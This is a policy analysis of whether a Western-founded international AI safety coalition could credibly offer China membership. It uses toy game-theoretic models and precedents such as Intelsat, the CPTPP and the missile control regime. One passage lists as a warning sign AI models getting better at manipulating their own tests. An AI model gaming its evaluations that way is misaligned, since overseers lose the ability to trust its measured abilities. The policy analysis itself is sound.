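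The US-China talks have produced contacts and broad promises, but no limit on either country's AI. They still give China a better alternative to joining a coalition's body, because Beijing can now receive warnings from Washington and influence what counts as an incident, all as an equal. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also see a benefit for Washington, which can learn about China's progress and weaknesses. If both sides get what they need from the talks, a coalition will have to offer China more than they do to persuade it to take a seat.

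### Would pressure bring China to accept limits?

Salib and Goldstein want to threaten trade limits because they expect China to reject any deal on the pace of AI development that fixes it in second place. Even a treaty that restricts both countries equally could do that, because if the United States is ahead when both stop, it stays ahead.

A simple example separates the influences on China's choice. Suppose its leaders value first place in AI at 10, a safe second place at 4 and a disaster at 0. They think that if they keep racing and avoid a disaster, they have a one-in-three chance of coming first. The race is then worth

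10 × ⅓ + 4 × ⅔ = 6

before they allow for a disaster. If they put the chance of disaster at *d*, the race is worth 6 × (1 − *d*). A deal that guarantees a safe second place is worth 4, so they would accept it only if *d* were above one third.

If trade limits cut their chance of coming first to one in ten, the race would be worth only 4.6 × (1 − *d*) to them. They would then accept second place if *d* were above 13%. The table shows how likely they must think a disaster is before they prefer a deal.

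| What the deal offers China | Without new trade limits | With trade limits if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe second place (4) | Above 33% | Above 13% |
| Second place with chips and other benefits (5) | Above 17% | Any chance |
| An equal chance of first place (7) | Any chance | Any chance |

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a deal would remove the danger and that both sides would keep to it. But it shows why Goldstein and Salib want a threat, which makes the same deal more attractive to China even if China is no more afraid of the danger. It also shows that benefits can have some of the same effect. A coalition's founders could use both by restricting chips for outsiders and supplying them to members.

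The threat could fail if trade limits pushed China to develop its own chips faster. China's leaders might also value independence enough to accept a lower chance of winning rather than give in. And the limits must end if China agrees, because Beijing gains nothing from the deal if it expects Washington to keep them.

McGuire also wants pressure but doubts that China would negotiate seriously now. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to the two countries' AI dialogue in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire thinks that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists misusing AI, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Beijing also distrusts arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

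McGuire therefore recommends tighter export controls alongside talks confined to safety. He argues that closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a lead of that size would equal about five to seven doublings. If China were that far behind, it would want limits on American AI, and McGuire expects it would keep an agreement because it would fear detection and reprisal.

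Washington has followed only part of this advice. It tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November, but it held the first AI dialogue inside the trade talks, where officials can easily link safety to tariffs and chips. McGuire's plan also conflicts with keeping a seat open for China if members are offered chips, since McGuire thinks neither the United States nor China should help the other develop advanced AI.

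McGuire's argument depends heavily on detection. He says an agreement with China would be impossible to verify today, yet he expects China to comply later because the United States would use better models to catch it cheating. Better models might find suspicious patterns in satellite images or intelligence reports, but they would not give inspectors access to a Chinese data centre. McGuire also gives little weight to Goldstein and Salib's objection. A larger American lead might make Beijing want an agreement more, but Beijing would also find it harder to accept permanent second place.

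### Could fear of losing control be enough?

A more hopeful view is that both governments will accept limits once they fear uncontrollable AI enough. In the example above, Chinese leaders who put the chance of disaster above one third would accept a safe second place without being threatened. The plan by Scher and colleagues for a joint US-Chinese ban on superintelligence depends on both governments becoming that afraid.

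There is some evidence that China and the United States share concerns about AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Xi keeps calling for human control, and Yuyuan Tantian found people in both countries more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier. In talks, nongovernmental experts have also found common ground on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass's interview with R. David Edelman, who took part in the talks for seven years.

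But the promises so far have required little sacrifice from either country. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire considers this sensible but calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because neither military would give up the advantages of AI elsewhere. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen goes beyond nuclear weapons, which is slight evidence against McGuire's view. But requiring a person to approve a major operation does not stop either military from using AI to plan it, choose its targets or guide its weapons.

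McGuire thinks fear would lead China to cooperate only after a shock, and compares its position with that of the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He argues that their nuclear talks had achieved nothing substantive before the crisis. That is nearly right, although both had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. Within nine months of the crisis, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. An AI disaster might also lead to agreement, but governments could instead blame each other for it, especially if they had not agreed on how to report such disasters.

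Strong fear would give China a reason to want limits on both itself and the United States, but a bilateral treaty could set those limits without China joining an American-led body. China would prefer the coalition only if the other members offered something Washington could not provide alone, such as Dutch chip-making machines or a rule binding developers in many countries.

### Joining, shadowing or refusing

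China could adopt rules similar to the coalition's at home without becoming a member. It did this with the Basel Committee's bank standards in the 1990s, long before it had a seat. Chinese companies can do the same. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

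China's likely response depends on what the founders ask for. The judgements below are rough and apply to rules that China had no part in drafting.

| Term | Most likely response | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests for dangerous abilities | Shadow | A say in revising the tests |
| Reporting serious incidents | A separate agreement with Washington | Useful warnings from other members |
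| Approval for large training runs | Refuse | Equal limits on American companies, access to better chips, or a disaster |
| Rejection of AI-powered repression | Refuse | A change in China's political leadership or system |
| A joint project to build advanced AI | Refuse, if the founders control it | A large share in decisions and technology |

It would suit Beijing well to shadow the coalition's AI testing rules without joining. Its regulators could use the coalition's methods, change whatever they disliked and call the result a Chinese standard. The founders would gain some safety, since a developer that looks for dangerous abilities may find them whoever wrote the test. But the founders would have no right to inspect the model or see the results, and China could drop the tests without breaking a promise.

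Following the rules without joining would work much less well for limits on training. A country that did this would take on most of the burdens of membership without gaining votes or chips, and its rivals could not confirm that it was complying. China would therefore either join on terms it had negotiated or ignore the limits. Forethought's "good standing" status would reward outsiders that comply, but only if they let the project verify their compliance.

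A refusal might not be final. In 1994 China called ten demands placed on it for entry to the GATT "not negotiable", but by 2001 it had accepted most of them at least in part. It could likewise reject an AI coalition in public while its officials explored better terms in private. The founders would then have to judge whether China was bargaining or had decided to stay out, and how long to leave the offer open while Chinese companies kept improving their models and chips.

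## Would the founders keep their promise to let China in?

The founders and China would each be judging whether the other was sincere about China joining. The founders would gain by promising China a seat at the start, but might later gain by withholding it or demanding more in return. China would have most reason to doubt the promise if a seat brought advanced chips or a share in building frontier AI.

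### Why an honest promise can fail

A promise is credible if the people who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain to explain why some promises aren't credible. A government that wants nobody to live on the plain may sincerely announce that it will never build flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the government's best choice, and anyone who foresees this can ignore the announcement.

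The founders of an AI body could find themselves in the same position. Suppose they ask China to hold back its largest training runs and open its data centres to inspectors before they vote on its entry. China's compliance is worth 5 to them, and they would lose 2 by sharing chips and votes with it. The promise looks good to them at the start because they expect to gain 5 − 2 = 3. Once China has complied, they keep the 5 either way, so they would get 5 by refusing entry and 3 by keeping their word. If China expects a refusal, it will not comply, and the founders will get nothing.

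The founders would be less tempted to break their promise if China could undo the steps it had taken to join. China could stop using the coalition's tests the day after a refusal, and the founders would lose what they had gained from them. But it could not recover the months it had delayed a model, or take back what inspectors had learned.

The balance of power might also shift while China waited. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states can fail to reach an agreement that would suit them all because one of them will later be strong enough to demand better terms. If the founders' lead in AI grew during the talks, they could ask China for more. If it shrank, China might decide it no longer needed the seat.

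### How likely must admission be?

Suppose membership is worth 10 to an applicant and staying out is worth 4. To apply, it must first comply with the rules, at a cost of 3 that it cannot recover. If its chance of admission is *p*, applying is worth

10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 3 = 1 + 6*p*.

This is at least 4 only if *p* is at least one half. If staying out becomes worth 6, applying is worth 3 + 4*p*, so the chance of admission must be at least three quarters for applying to be worth as much as staying out.

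| Value of staying out | Chance of admission needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 7 | 100% |

WAICO, better Chinese chips and a direct channel to Washington all make staying out more attractive to China. A promise that was believable enough to persuade China to join when the coalition began might therefore not be enough a few years later, even if the founders had done nothing to damage it.

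High odds are hard to reach under a consensus rule because one determined opponent can keep China out. If 12 members decide independently and each is 95% likely to accept China, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹², or about 54%. That is just enough for an applicant whose outside option is worth 4, but too low for one whose outside option is worth 6. To give China a three-quarters chance, each member would have to be about 98% likely to agree. Governments influence one another, so the true odds could be higher or lower than this calculation suggests.

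Even guaranteed admission may not be enough to make applying worthwhile if the members can add demands later. Once the applicant has spent 3, it would accept further demands costing up to 6, because joining would still leave it no worse off than staying out. But if it had known at the start that those demands would cost more than 3, it would never have applied. China's trade negotiator made a similar complaint in 1994, when he accused GATT members of constantly moving the target.

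### Friends enter first

Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, has done much of the research on who gets into international organisations. In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) studied membership of 231 bodies with an economic role between 1949 and 2014. They left out organisations that accept any state, so existing members had a choice about whom to admit. They measured political alignment by military alliances and similarity of UN voting, and economic ties by trade. Countries that were politically closer to the members were more likely to belong, even after allowing for trade. Davis and Pratt also compared the weight of the two motives and estimated that political alignment accounted for 44% of membership decisions.

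The 44% figure covers the founders' choice of one another and states' decisions to join or stay, as well as members' decisions on applicants, so it is not the share of applicants turned away for political reasons. In the study, economic ties account for more than half of the decisions, and such ties would favour a trading power as large as China. But the study covers economic bodies, and politics would probably weigh more heavily in one that dealt with military technology.

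Vague entry rules make it easier to favour friends. According to *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025), governments often make the rules vague on purpose, and few organisations give every applicant a standard compliance review. In *Members Only*, an interview with Davis, Genieser compares these organisations to golf clubs, where a newcomer needs a sponsor, rather than soccer teams, which choose players for their performance. The United States helped Japan join the GATT without making it remove substantial trade barriers, and supported South Korea's entry to the OECD even though South Korea had reservations about opening its financial system. But it has used its power to block Iran's entry to the WTO as leverage in nuclear talks. *Joining the Club*, by Davis and Wilf, found that political ties, rather than the gains from trade, determine who joins the GATT and the WTO.

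Davis and Pratt also present China as a case of political exclusion. They say it was close to GATT approval when the Tiananmen killings halted the talks in 1989. This overstates China's progress, since negotiators had only just begun to discuss terms. Western governments also had economic complaints.

Their most useful point for an AI coalition is that members rarely expel anyone, so a state that gets in can count on the benefits, and the others lose most of their leverage over it. Because a seat would be hard to take away, it is more valuable to China, and the founders would hesitate to grant it.

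### Twenty-two years outside the missile regime

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and the parts and technology for making them. China was not a member, but in the 1990s it promised Washington that it would follow the main guidelines, and in 2002 it published export controls that resembled the regime's own. It applied to join in 2004. Members decide by consensus, and when they discussed the application that October, they did not agree to admit China, which is still not a member.

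The United States was the main obstacle. American officials pointed to Chinese companies that were still selling missile technology to countries such as Iran, and on which the United States had repeatedly imposed sanctions. The objection was serious because a member that did not enforce its own export laws would have gained a veto and access to sensitive discussions about smuggling. But in the same year the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China, with American support, despite doubts about its nuclear exports to Pakistan. The founders of an AI body could likewise find a good reason to refuse China, or overlook its faults, depending on what else they wanted from it.

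China kept its export controls after it failed to get into the missile regime. The regime's members therefore got part of what they wanted without giving China a seat, as the founders do in the example above. They also kept China from voting on later applicants. India joined the regime in June 2016, while China was blocking India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Five years in the queue for a trade agreement

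The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is the closest parallel to a Western-first coalition with an open seat. The United States and eleven other Pacific countries negotiated its predecessor without China. American leaders argued that they should write the region's trade rules before China did, but said that China might join later if it met the standards. The United States pulled out in 2017, and the other eleven went ahead with the CPTPP, which new members could join.

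China applied to join the CPTPP trade agreement on 16 September 2021, and Taiwan applied six days later. *爭取加入CPTPP根本就是一個假議題* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese opinion column, explains that an applicant must be able to meet the agreement's high standards, have a good record of keeping its trade commitments, and win the consent of every member. That now means twelve approvals, according to Korea Pro's *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable* (2026).

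The members passed over both applications again on 27 November 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that they agreed to open talks with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, and to finish their talks with Uruguay soon. All four countries had applied after China.

| Applicant | Applied | Position at the end of November 2026 |
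|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | February 2021 | Signed in July 2023; a member since December 2024 |
| China | September 2021 | Not among the applicants chosen for talks |
| Taiwan | September 2021 | Not among the applicants chosen for talks |
| Costa Rica | 2022 | Completed its talks, then withdrew in October 2026 |
| Uruguay | 2022 | In talks |
| UAE, Indonesia, Philippines | 2024 or later | Talks agreed |

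Britain went from application to signature in 29 months, while China had waited 62 months without being chosen for talks. Political alignment may explain some of this, because Britain is an ally or close partner of several members. But Britain was also much nearer to meeting the rules. China would have to change how it supports state-owned companies, limits data transfers and restricts independent trade unions. Its record in the WTO also gives members reason to doubt that it would carry out such changes. Britain had the advantage on both politics and compliance, so comparing it with China cannot show how much each mattered.

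Taiwan is a better test, because it is friendly to most CPTPP members and its economy already fits the rules fairly well. Yet members had not set up a working group on its application by mid-November, according to Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP 專家：爭取海外支持也需確保國內共識* (2026). Taiwan's representative in London blamed members' fear of economic coercion by Beijing. Michael Reilly, Britain's former representative in Taipei, argued that governments with more urgent concerns would not take that risk unless convinced that Taiwan's entry was worth it. In late November a Japanese newspaper also identified China as the political obstacle, according to 三立新聞網's *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP！日學者：台灣充分滿足各項條件*. So political alignment did not get Taiwan in, and China has influenced the order of entry from outside, as it did before both joined the WTO.

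Members are divided over admitting China. Vietnam, which chaired the agreement in 2026, has publicly supported its entry, according to 陳. But admission requires consensus, so Vietnam's support does little to help China while other members object. Opponents also have an easier option than rejecting the application, which is to leave it pending. They then avoid an open quarrel with Beijing and do not have to say what would satisfy them.

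Even friendly countries expect a long process. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called joining "unavoidable" in October but thought a final deal would almost certainly not come before his term ends in June 2030. Applicants can also withdraw, as Costa Rica did just before it was due to sign, partly because its farmers and other producers objected.

### Pax Silica and the letter about choosing sides

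Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, offers more recent evidence. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, launched it in December 2025 with countries including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) reported that Norway was due to become the fifteenth member in May. Nine more parties signed on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

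The group exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China, so Washington is unlikely to offer China a seat there. American policy on AI exports also explicitly excludes Chinese participants. The Commerce Department has invited companies to form consortia that would sell complete AI systems abroad. Yang, in *Washington launches export initiative*, reported that no participant, not even a subcontractor, may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern", which is legally defined to include China.

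Reuters first reported the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" on 14 August 2026. In the draft, officials wrote that the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June could not belong to both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An American official summarised the message as "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy replied that politicising technology would hold back AI and serve nobody.

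The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, and the wording could still change, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in the Astana Times. The department also had not publicly adopted the policy when The Times of Central Asia published *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) a week after the leak.

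The leak does not seem to have changed much. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, made no public comment and stayed in both. Four days after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed with China's to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan has joined only the Chinese body but wants closer ties with American companies. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in late August that American firms had the most advanced chips and models while China's open models were much cheaper, and that Uzbekistan wanted both. Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* also doubted that the ultimatum would work, noting that the head of Italy's digital agency had attended China's AI conference in July and endorsed Xi's position, although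 Italy belongs to Pax Silica.

An unsent draft about other countries is only indirect evidence of how Washington would treat a Chinese application. But if a coalition applied the same rule to all its members, China could join only by leaving WAICO, which it founded. Leaving would be another large sacrifice, and China would find it hard to recover most of what it gave up if the members then refused to admit it or expelled it.

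There are signs of more flexibility. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. In January, before WAICO existed, Helberg was asked about partners with close ties to China, and he said that some issues were more sensitive than others, distinguishing minerals from chip-making. A coalition could treat China's own membership the same way, for example by including it in work on testing but not on chips. A later administration might also take a different view, but it could abandon a generous promise as easily as a hostile draft.

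### Could China's present government accept a condition on repression?

In June, Amodei proposed requiring members to reject AI-powered repression, which would be the hardest condition for China to meet. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how the Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and control ethnic minorities. In Xinjiang, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, but researchers and journalists have also documented these practices for years.

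China would find some of the specific safeguards easier to accept than the general principle. It could promise not to use fully autonomous weapons against its own people, because that would probably require little change at present. It could also agree not to buy personal data in bulk from companies and still carry on with surveillance, since Chinese authorities can order companies to hand data over. It might tolerate a right to legal advice from AI in a dispute over a traffic fine, but hardly in the trial of a dissident. Courts that could hold officials to account would be harder still to accept. In 2017 China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a Western idea.

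China sometimes accepts political terms if they are formal enough. In the investment agreement it negotiated with the European Union in 2020, it promised to work towards ratifying two international conventions against forced labour. It met that condition on paper by ratifying them in 2022, but foreign accusations of forced labour in Xinjiang continued. China did not get the agreement either, because the European Parliament had already frozen it after the two sides imposed sanctions on each other over Xinjiang, with China's targeting members of the Parliament.

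A condition on repression would therefore exclude the present Chinese government if the founders seriously enforced it. If they accepted compliance on paper, China might get in, but the condition would protect nobody. They could also enforce it selectively. Pax Silica has no condition like Amodei's, but Washington welcomed Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, as a member for its minerals. Beijing could reasonably conclude from that that the founders would judge its politics more harshly than those of a country whose resources they wanted.

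Democracies may have good reasons to exclude a government like China's from a coalition that shares weapons and intelligence, but then they should not describe China's seat as open. A Chinese official who favoured testing AI models could not use the offer to win support in Beijing, because no amount of testing would get China in.

### Why the founders might keep their word

The best reason to admit China is that its developers can cause harm in member states too. Suppose that, without common rules, the founders' developers and Chinese developers would each cause two serious accidents in a decade, and that good rules prevent half of them. A coalition without China would reduce the total from four to three. Admitting China would reduce it to two, so its entry would prevent as many accidents as founding the body. The founders would gain less from admitting China if it already followed the rules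 from outside, so following them could weaken its case for a seat.

In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (2024), a review of Davis's research, the political scientist Allison Carnegie makes other arguments for letting rivals in. Membership can restrain them even if they remain rivals, as arms control arrangements arguably do, and regular meetings can clear up misunderstandings. Carnegie also suggests that the organisation might change to make room for a rival instead of only asking the rival to change, a possibility Davis's work mostly leaves aside.

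Breaking the promise could also damage the founders' reputation. Countries deciding between American and Chinese AI, such as Indonesia or Brazil, would see how the coalition treated an applicant that had met its terms, and might trust its promises to them less. Chipmakers would probably lobby for China's admission too.

That lobbying worries people who think the founders would admit China on terms that are too lenient. A president might want a success to announce at a summit, and some allies might value sales to China more than strict inspections. Davis observes that as organisations grow, more members try to bring in their friends, and that many people now ask whether it was a mistake to admit China to the WTO. Expulsion is rare, so the founders could not easily undo a mistaken admission. Even without admitting China, Washington could give away its best incentive by licensing sales of better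 chips in return for something unrelated, such as farm purchases.

China also has a commitment problem. Carnegie notes that existing members fear a rival will reform to gain entry and then backslide, because by then they have already granted the main reward. The founders' natural response is to demand more before admission, but this makes it harder for China to rely on their promise. If they raised the burden of complying in advance from 3 to 4 in the original example, China would need a two-thirds chance of admission, instead of one half, before it was worth applying.

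## Which entry terms would make the seat more credible?

Founders who want China to believe their offer of a seat have to give up some of their freedom to refuse China entry. The seven terms below address different doubts, so a coalition would probably need several of them.

| Entry term | China's doubt | What the founders give up |
|---|---|---|
| Published technical criteria | Members will judge its politics, not its conduct | The right to refuse a government they dislike |
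| Admission by supermajority | One hostile member will block it | Each member's veto |
| Votes or equity in reserve | Others will have taken all the influence | Early income and some control |
| A ladder to full membership | It will pay all the costs before it gets anything | Some benefits before China fully complies |
| Consultation on the draft | The rules will suit only the founders | Time and some control over the text |
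| A dated renegotiation | The founders' privileges will be permanent | Lasting control |
| Benefits for outsiders that comply | A refusal will leave it with only the costs | Part of the incentive to join |

### Technical criteria and a vote that one member cannot block

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, doubts that the two countries will soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system or from AI-enabled biological attacks. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, wants them to agree in advance on warning signs that would lead both to slow or pause particular kinds of development. Such signs would include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and models getting better at manipulating their own tests.

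Wagman proposes a pact between rivals, but a coalition could base its entry criteria on the same signs. An applicant would have to show that it watches for those signs and can stop a training run.

A simple entry criterion that looks neutral can depend on a political decision made elsewhere. Intelsat's founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), let any state in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) join. Members set an applicant's financial conditions but had no general right to reject it. The rule still kept Beijing out at first, because Taiwan's government held China's ITU seat until 1972.

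An AI body would also have to stop members from raising the entry standard during the talks. It could let them change the standard only if the new version applied to them too, so that a stricter one would also burden the founders. An assessor the founders did not control would judge the results by a fixed date. The founders would then have to admit China if it passed, whatever they thought of its treatment of dissidents.

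China would be much more likely to gain admission under a supermajority rule than under a unanimity rule. Suppose 12 members decide independently and each is 70% likely to accept China. The chance that all 12 agree is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, but the chance that at least eight agree is about 72%. The threshold should count members as well as weighted votes, or a dominant founder could still refuse China by itself.

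WTO members wait for consensus before admitting a country, although their treaty permits a two-thirds vote. An AI body would therefore need a deadline for voting on China's entry, perhaps 60 days after the assessor's report. It would also have to limit what members could do after losing that vote. If the only country that makes a vital chip-making machine could still refuse to supply China, it could withhold much of the benefit of joining.

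### Reserved votes and a ladder with dates

Intelsat's founders set aside up to 17% of the votes for states that joined later. Each founder's share would shrink in proportion as new members joined, so the founders knew from the start how much voting power they could lose.

Under Forethought's plan for an AI project, China might join after others had bought the equity on sale. Reserving a block of equity for absent states with large computing capacity would prevent this. The founders would lose some early income, since the project would sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs.

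A formula could also make the seat more credible. From 1973, each Intelsat member's share followed its use of the satellites, so a newcomer's share could grow without a vote. Intelsat's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) had already proposed that a state joining during an annual adjustment could receive a share based on its use. An AI body could allocate votes according to the computing power each member opened to inspection. China would then gain influence by declaring its data centres, although the formula would also reward members for building more of them.

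A ladder would take China from observer to technical participant to full member, and spread the costs of joining over the climb. In the earlier example, an applicant valued membership at 10 and staying out at 4, and spent 3 on complying before the vote. It needed a 50% chance of admission to make applying worthwhile. If it spends only 1 before the vote and the other 2 after admission, it ends with 7 if the members accept it and 3 if they refuse. With a chance of admission *p*, applying is worth

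7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*.

This reaches 4 when *p* is 25%, half the chance it needed before.

FATF admitted China in stages, with a little over two years as an observer before it became a member. The risk of staged entry is that a country gets stuck partway. Forethought has suggested giving founders full access to the technology and later members less, but that would be staged entry only if later members could move up. Intelsat let a government that had signed its 1964 agreement but not yet approved it send an observer who could speak but not vote, but only for the first nine months. An AI body could go further and move China to the next stage automatically on a set date unless members voted to stop it.

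### Consulting China before the text is final

China has complained that a few Western states wrote the Budapest Convention. To address the same concern here, the founders could publish a draft, give every government 60 days to comment, and reply in writing to each objection. China would have no vote at this stage, so the founders could still reject its proposals, but they would have to explain why.

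The founders could also borrow text that China helped write, such as the joint US-Chinese guidelines that IFP recommends. If the coalition adopted them as its technical annex, China would have co-written part of the rules before applying to join.

Consulting China would cause delay, but the arguments it might start among the founders would matter more. China could offer Japan or South Korea a trade concession for supporting a weaker clause. It could also comment at length and then stay out, leaving the founders with looser rules and no new member. The founders could limit this risk by making some of the looser rules take effect only when China joined.

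### How Intelsat renegotiated its founding terms

Intelsat is the best precedent for founders who promise to reopen their own rules. In 1964 the United States wanted a global satellite system quickly and agreed on interim terms with a small group, mainly European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. It held 61.0% of the votes. Forethought's history gives 60.1%, but the shares listed in the treaty add up to 100% only with the higher figure. If latecomers had taken their full 17%, the American share would have fallen to 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6%, still a majority.

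The other founders accepted this partly because the agreement committed everyone to negotiate permanent terms. A committee had to recommend them by 1 January 1969, and the members aimed to bring them into force a year later. The new terms had to keep membership open to all ITU members and give every party a chance to help set general policy. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

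Talks began in February 1969. Japan and Australia offered a promising compromise a year later, and the final text opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981), more than three years after the target date.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
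|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, with a floor of 50.6% | No more than 40% on the board |
| Latecomers' votes | Up to 17% together | No joint limit; votes mostly followed use |
| Could the United States decide most questions alone? | Yes, if enough others attended | No |
| Could it block a major decision alone? | Yes | No; it needed at least three other governors |

The last row follows from an unusual exception to the board's voting rule. A substantive decision normally needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block it. But it also passed if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three held.

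COMSAT, the company that represented the United States and managed the system, expected its share to be "around 40 percent" under the new terms (COMSAT, 1973). It kept a technical management contract until February 1979, which made the loss of control more gradual.

This renegotiation was not the reason China joined. Taiwan's government had entered Intelsat as the Republic of China and approved the permanent agreement in February 1972. China aktuell, a German journal, reported in autumn 1976 that the members' assembly had accepted Beijing in Taiwan's place, with at least 95 states in favour. Taiwan gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left three months later. Beijing joined on 16 August 1977, almost exactly thirteen years after Intelsat's founding. By then Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to more than 100, according to COMSAT (1978).

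Intelsat shows that a dominant founder can keep a promise to share power with its allies. It is much weaker evidence about sharing power with a rival, because Beijing took no part in the bargain and joined after most governments had switched diplomatic recognition to it.

The renegotiation clause also had a flaw. The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States. During a three-year delay, the length of software task that AI can complete would double about five times at the seven-month rate IFP cites, or about ten times at the 3.6-month rate METR reported in November 2026. An AI body could reverse the default by making the founders' extra votes and vetoes expire on a set date unless members, including later entrants, renewed them. The safety rules would stay in force, so nobody could escape them by letting the talks fail.

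American leaders in 1964 gave up future influence that they expected to lose anyway. Forethought notes that Washington may be less willing to do the same in AI if its dominance is growing. The Financial Stability Forum expanded in 2009, when its members needed the newcomers' help, and setting an entry date in a treaty cannot guarantee that members will need such help when the date arrives.

### Benefits for states that comply without joining

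An outsider that follows the rules could receive some benefits whether or not the members admitted it. If these benefits were worth 2 in the original example, and the applicant spent all 3 before the vote, it would end with 3 instead of 1 if refused. The chance of admission it needed would again fall from 50% to 25%.

Two earlier treaties made similar provisions for non-members. Under its permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, Intelsat charged every applicant the same rate for the same use of its satellites, and users who were not members could complain about their treatment. The Montreal Protocol allowed its parties to trade restricted chemicals with a non-member if a meeting of the parties found that the non-member fully complied.

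The drawback is that membership would become less attractive. In the example, the gain from admission falls from 6 to 4, so China might choose to comply without joining. That could suit founders who care mainly about safety, provided inspectors could check China's conduct. The founders could reserve votes and the best chips for members, and give complying outsiders incident warnings, safety research and access to models through a monitored online service.

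### Safeguards that also make the seat less attractive

The founders would want protection too, because China could change its conduct after they had admitted it. But if safeguards reduced the value of membership in the original example from 10 to 9, China would need a 60% chance of admission instead of 50%. The safeguards would help only if they raised China's chance of admission by more than a fifth.

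During probation, China might vote on technical questions but not on treaty amendments or new applicants. Members could watch how it behaved before it gained any power to obstruct them. For China, probation would mean obeying rules that others could still change without its consent. A fixed end date would make this easier to accept, as it did with the twelve-year safeguard in China's WTO terms.

With staged access, China would first rent computing power in members' data centres and later buy chips in batches. It could use models online before receiving any copies. The founders could stop at any step, but for that reason Beijing would value each step less and keep paying for its own chip industry. The founders would also need to know where the chips go. IFP recommends closing gaps in chip controls and tracking sales to extend the American lead, but the same systems could support a rationing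 scheme.

Suspension is the strongest safeguard and the easiest to abuse. Intelsat suspended a member's rights automatically if a payment was three months late. Under the permanent agreement, a member that broke most other rules had three months after a formal notice to correct the problem before the board could suspend it. Removing a member required the approval of two thirds of the members voting.

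Three months is too long to wait if a dangerous training run is under way. An AI body could halt the run at once but let the member keep voting and buying chips until an independent panel had heard its case. A closed list of the breaches that justify suspension would also assure China that members could not suspend it over a dispute about trade or Taiwan. The seat would still be less valuable to China, because a panel can make mistakes and members might ignore its ruling in a crisis.

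### Where does Taiwan fit?

Founders have to decide Taiwan's status before they offer China a seat, because Beijing would read the decision as part of the offer.

If Taiwan were a full founding member, Beijing might demand its removal as a condition of joining. Something close to this happened at Intelsat. When Beijing joined in 1977, it declared the earlier signatures in China's name "illegal and null and void", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. The 1971 agreement protected members from being forced to leave as a direct result of a change in their ITU status, but Taiwan still lost its place.

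Leaving Taiwan out would remove that obstacle, but a body that rationed advanced chips would depend on Taiwanese factories, and Taiwan would have good reason to object if others decided to supply chips to a government that threatens it. The founders could sign supply and security agreements with Taiwan's authorities and companies, but these would protect Taiwan less than a vote would.

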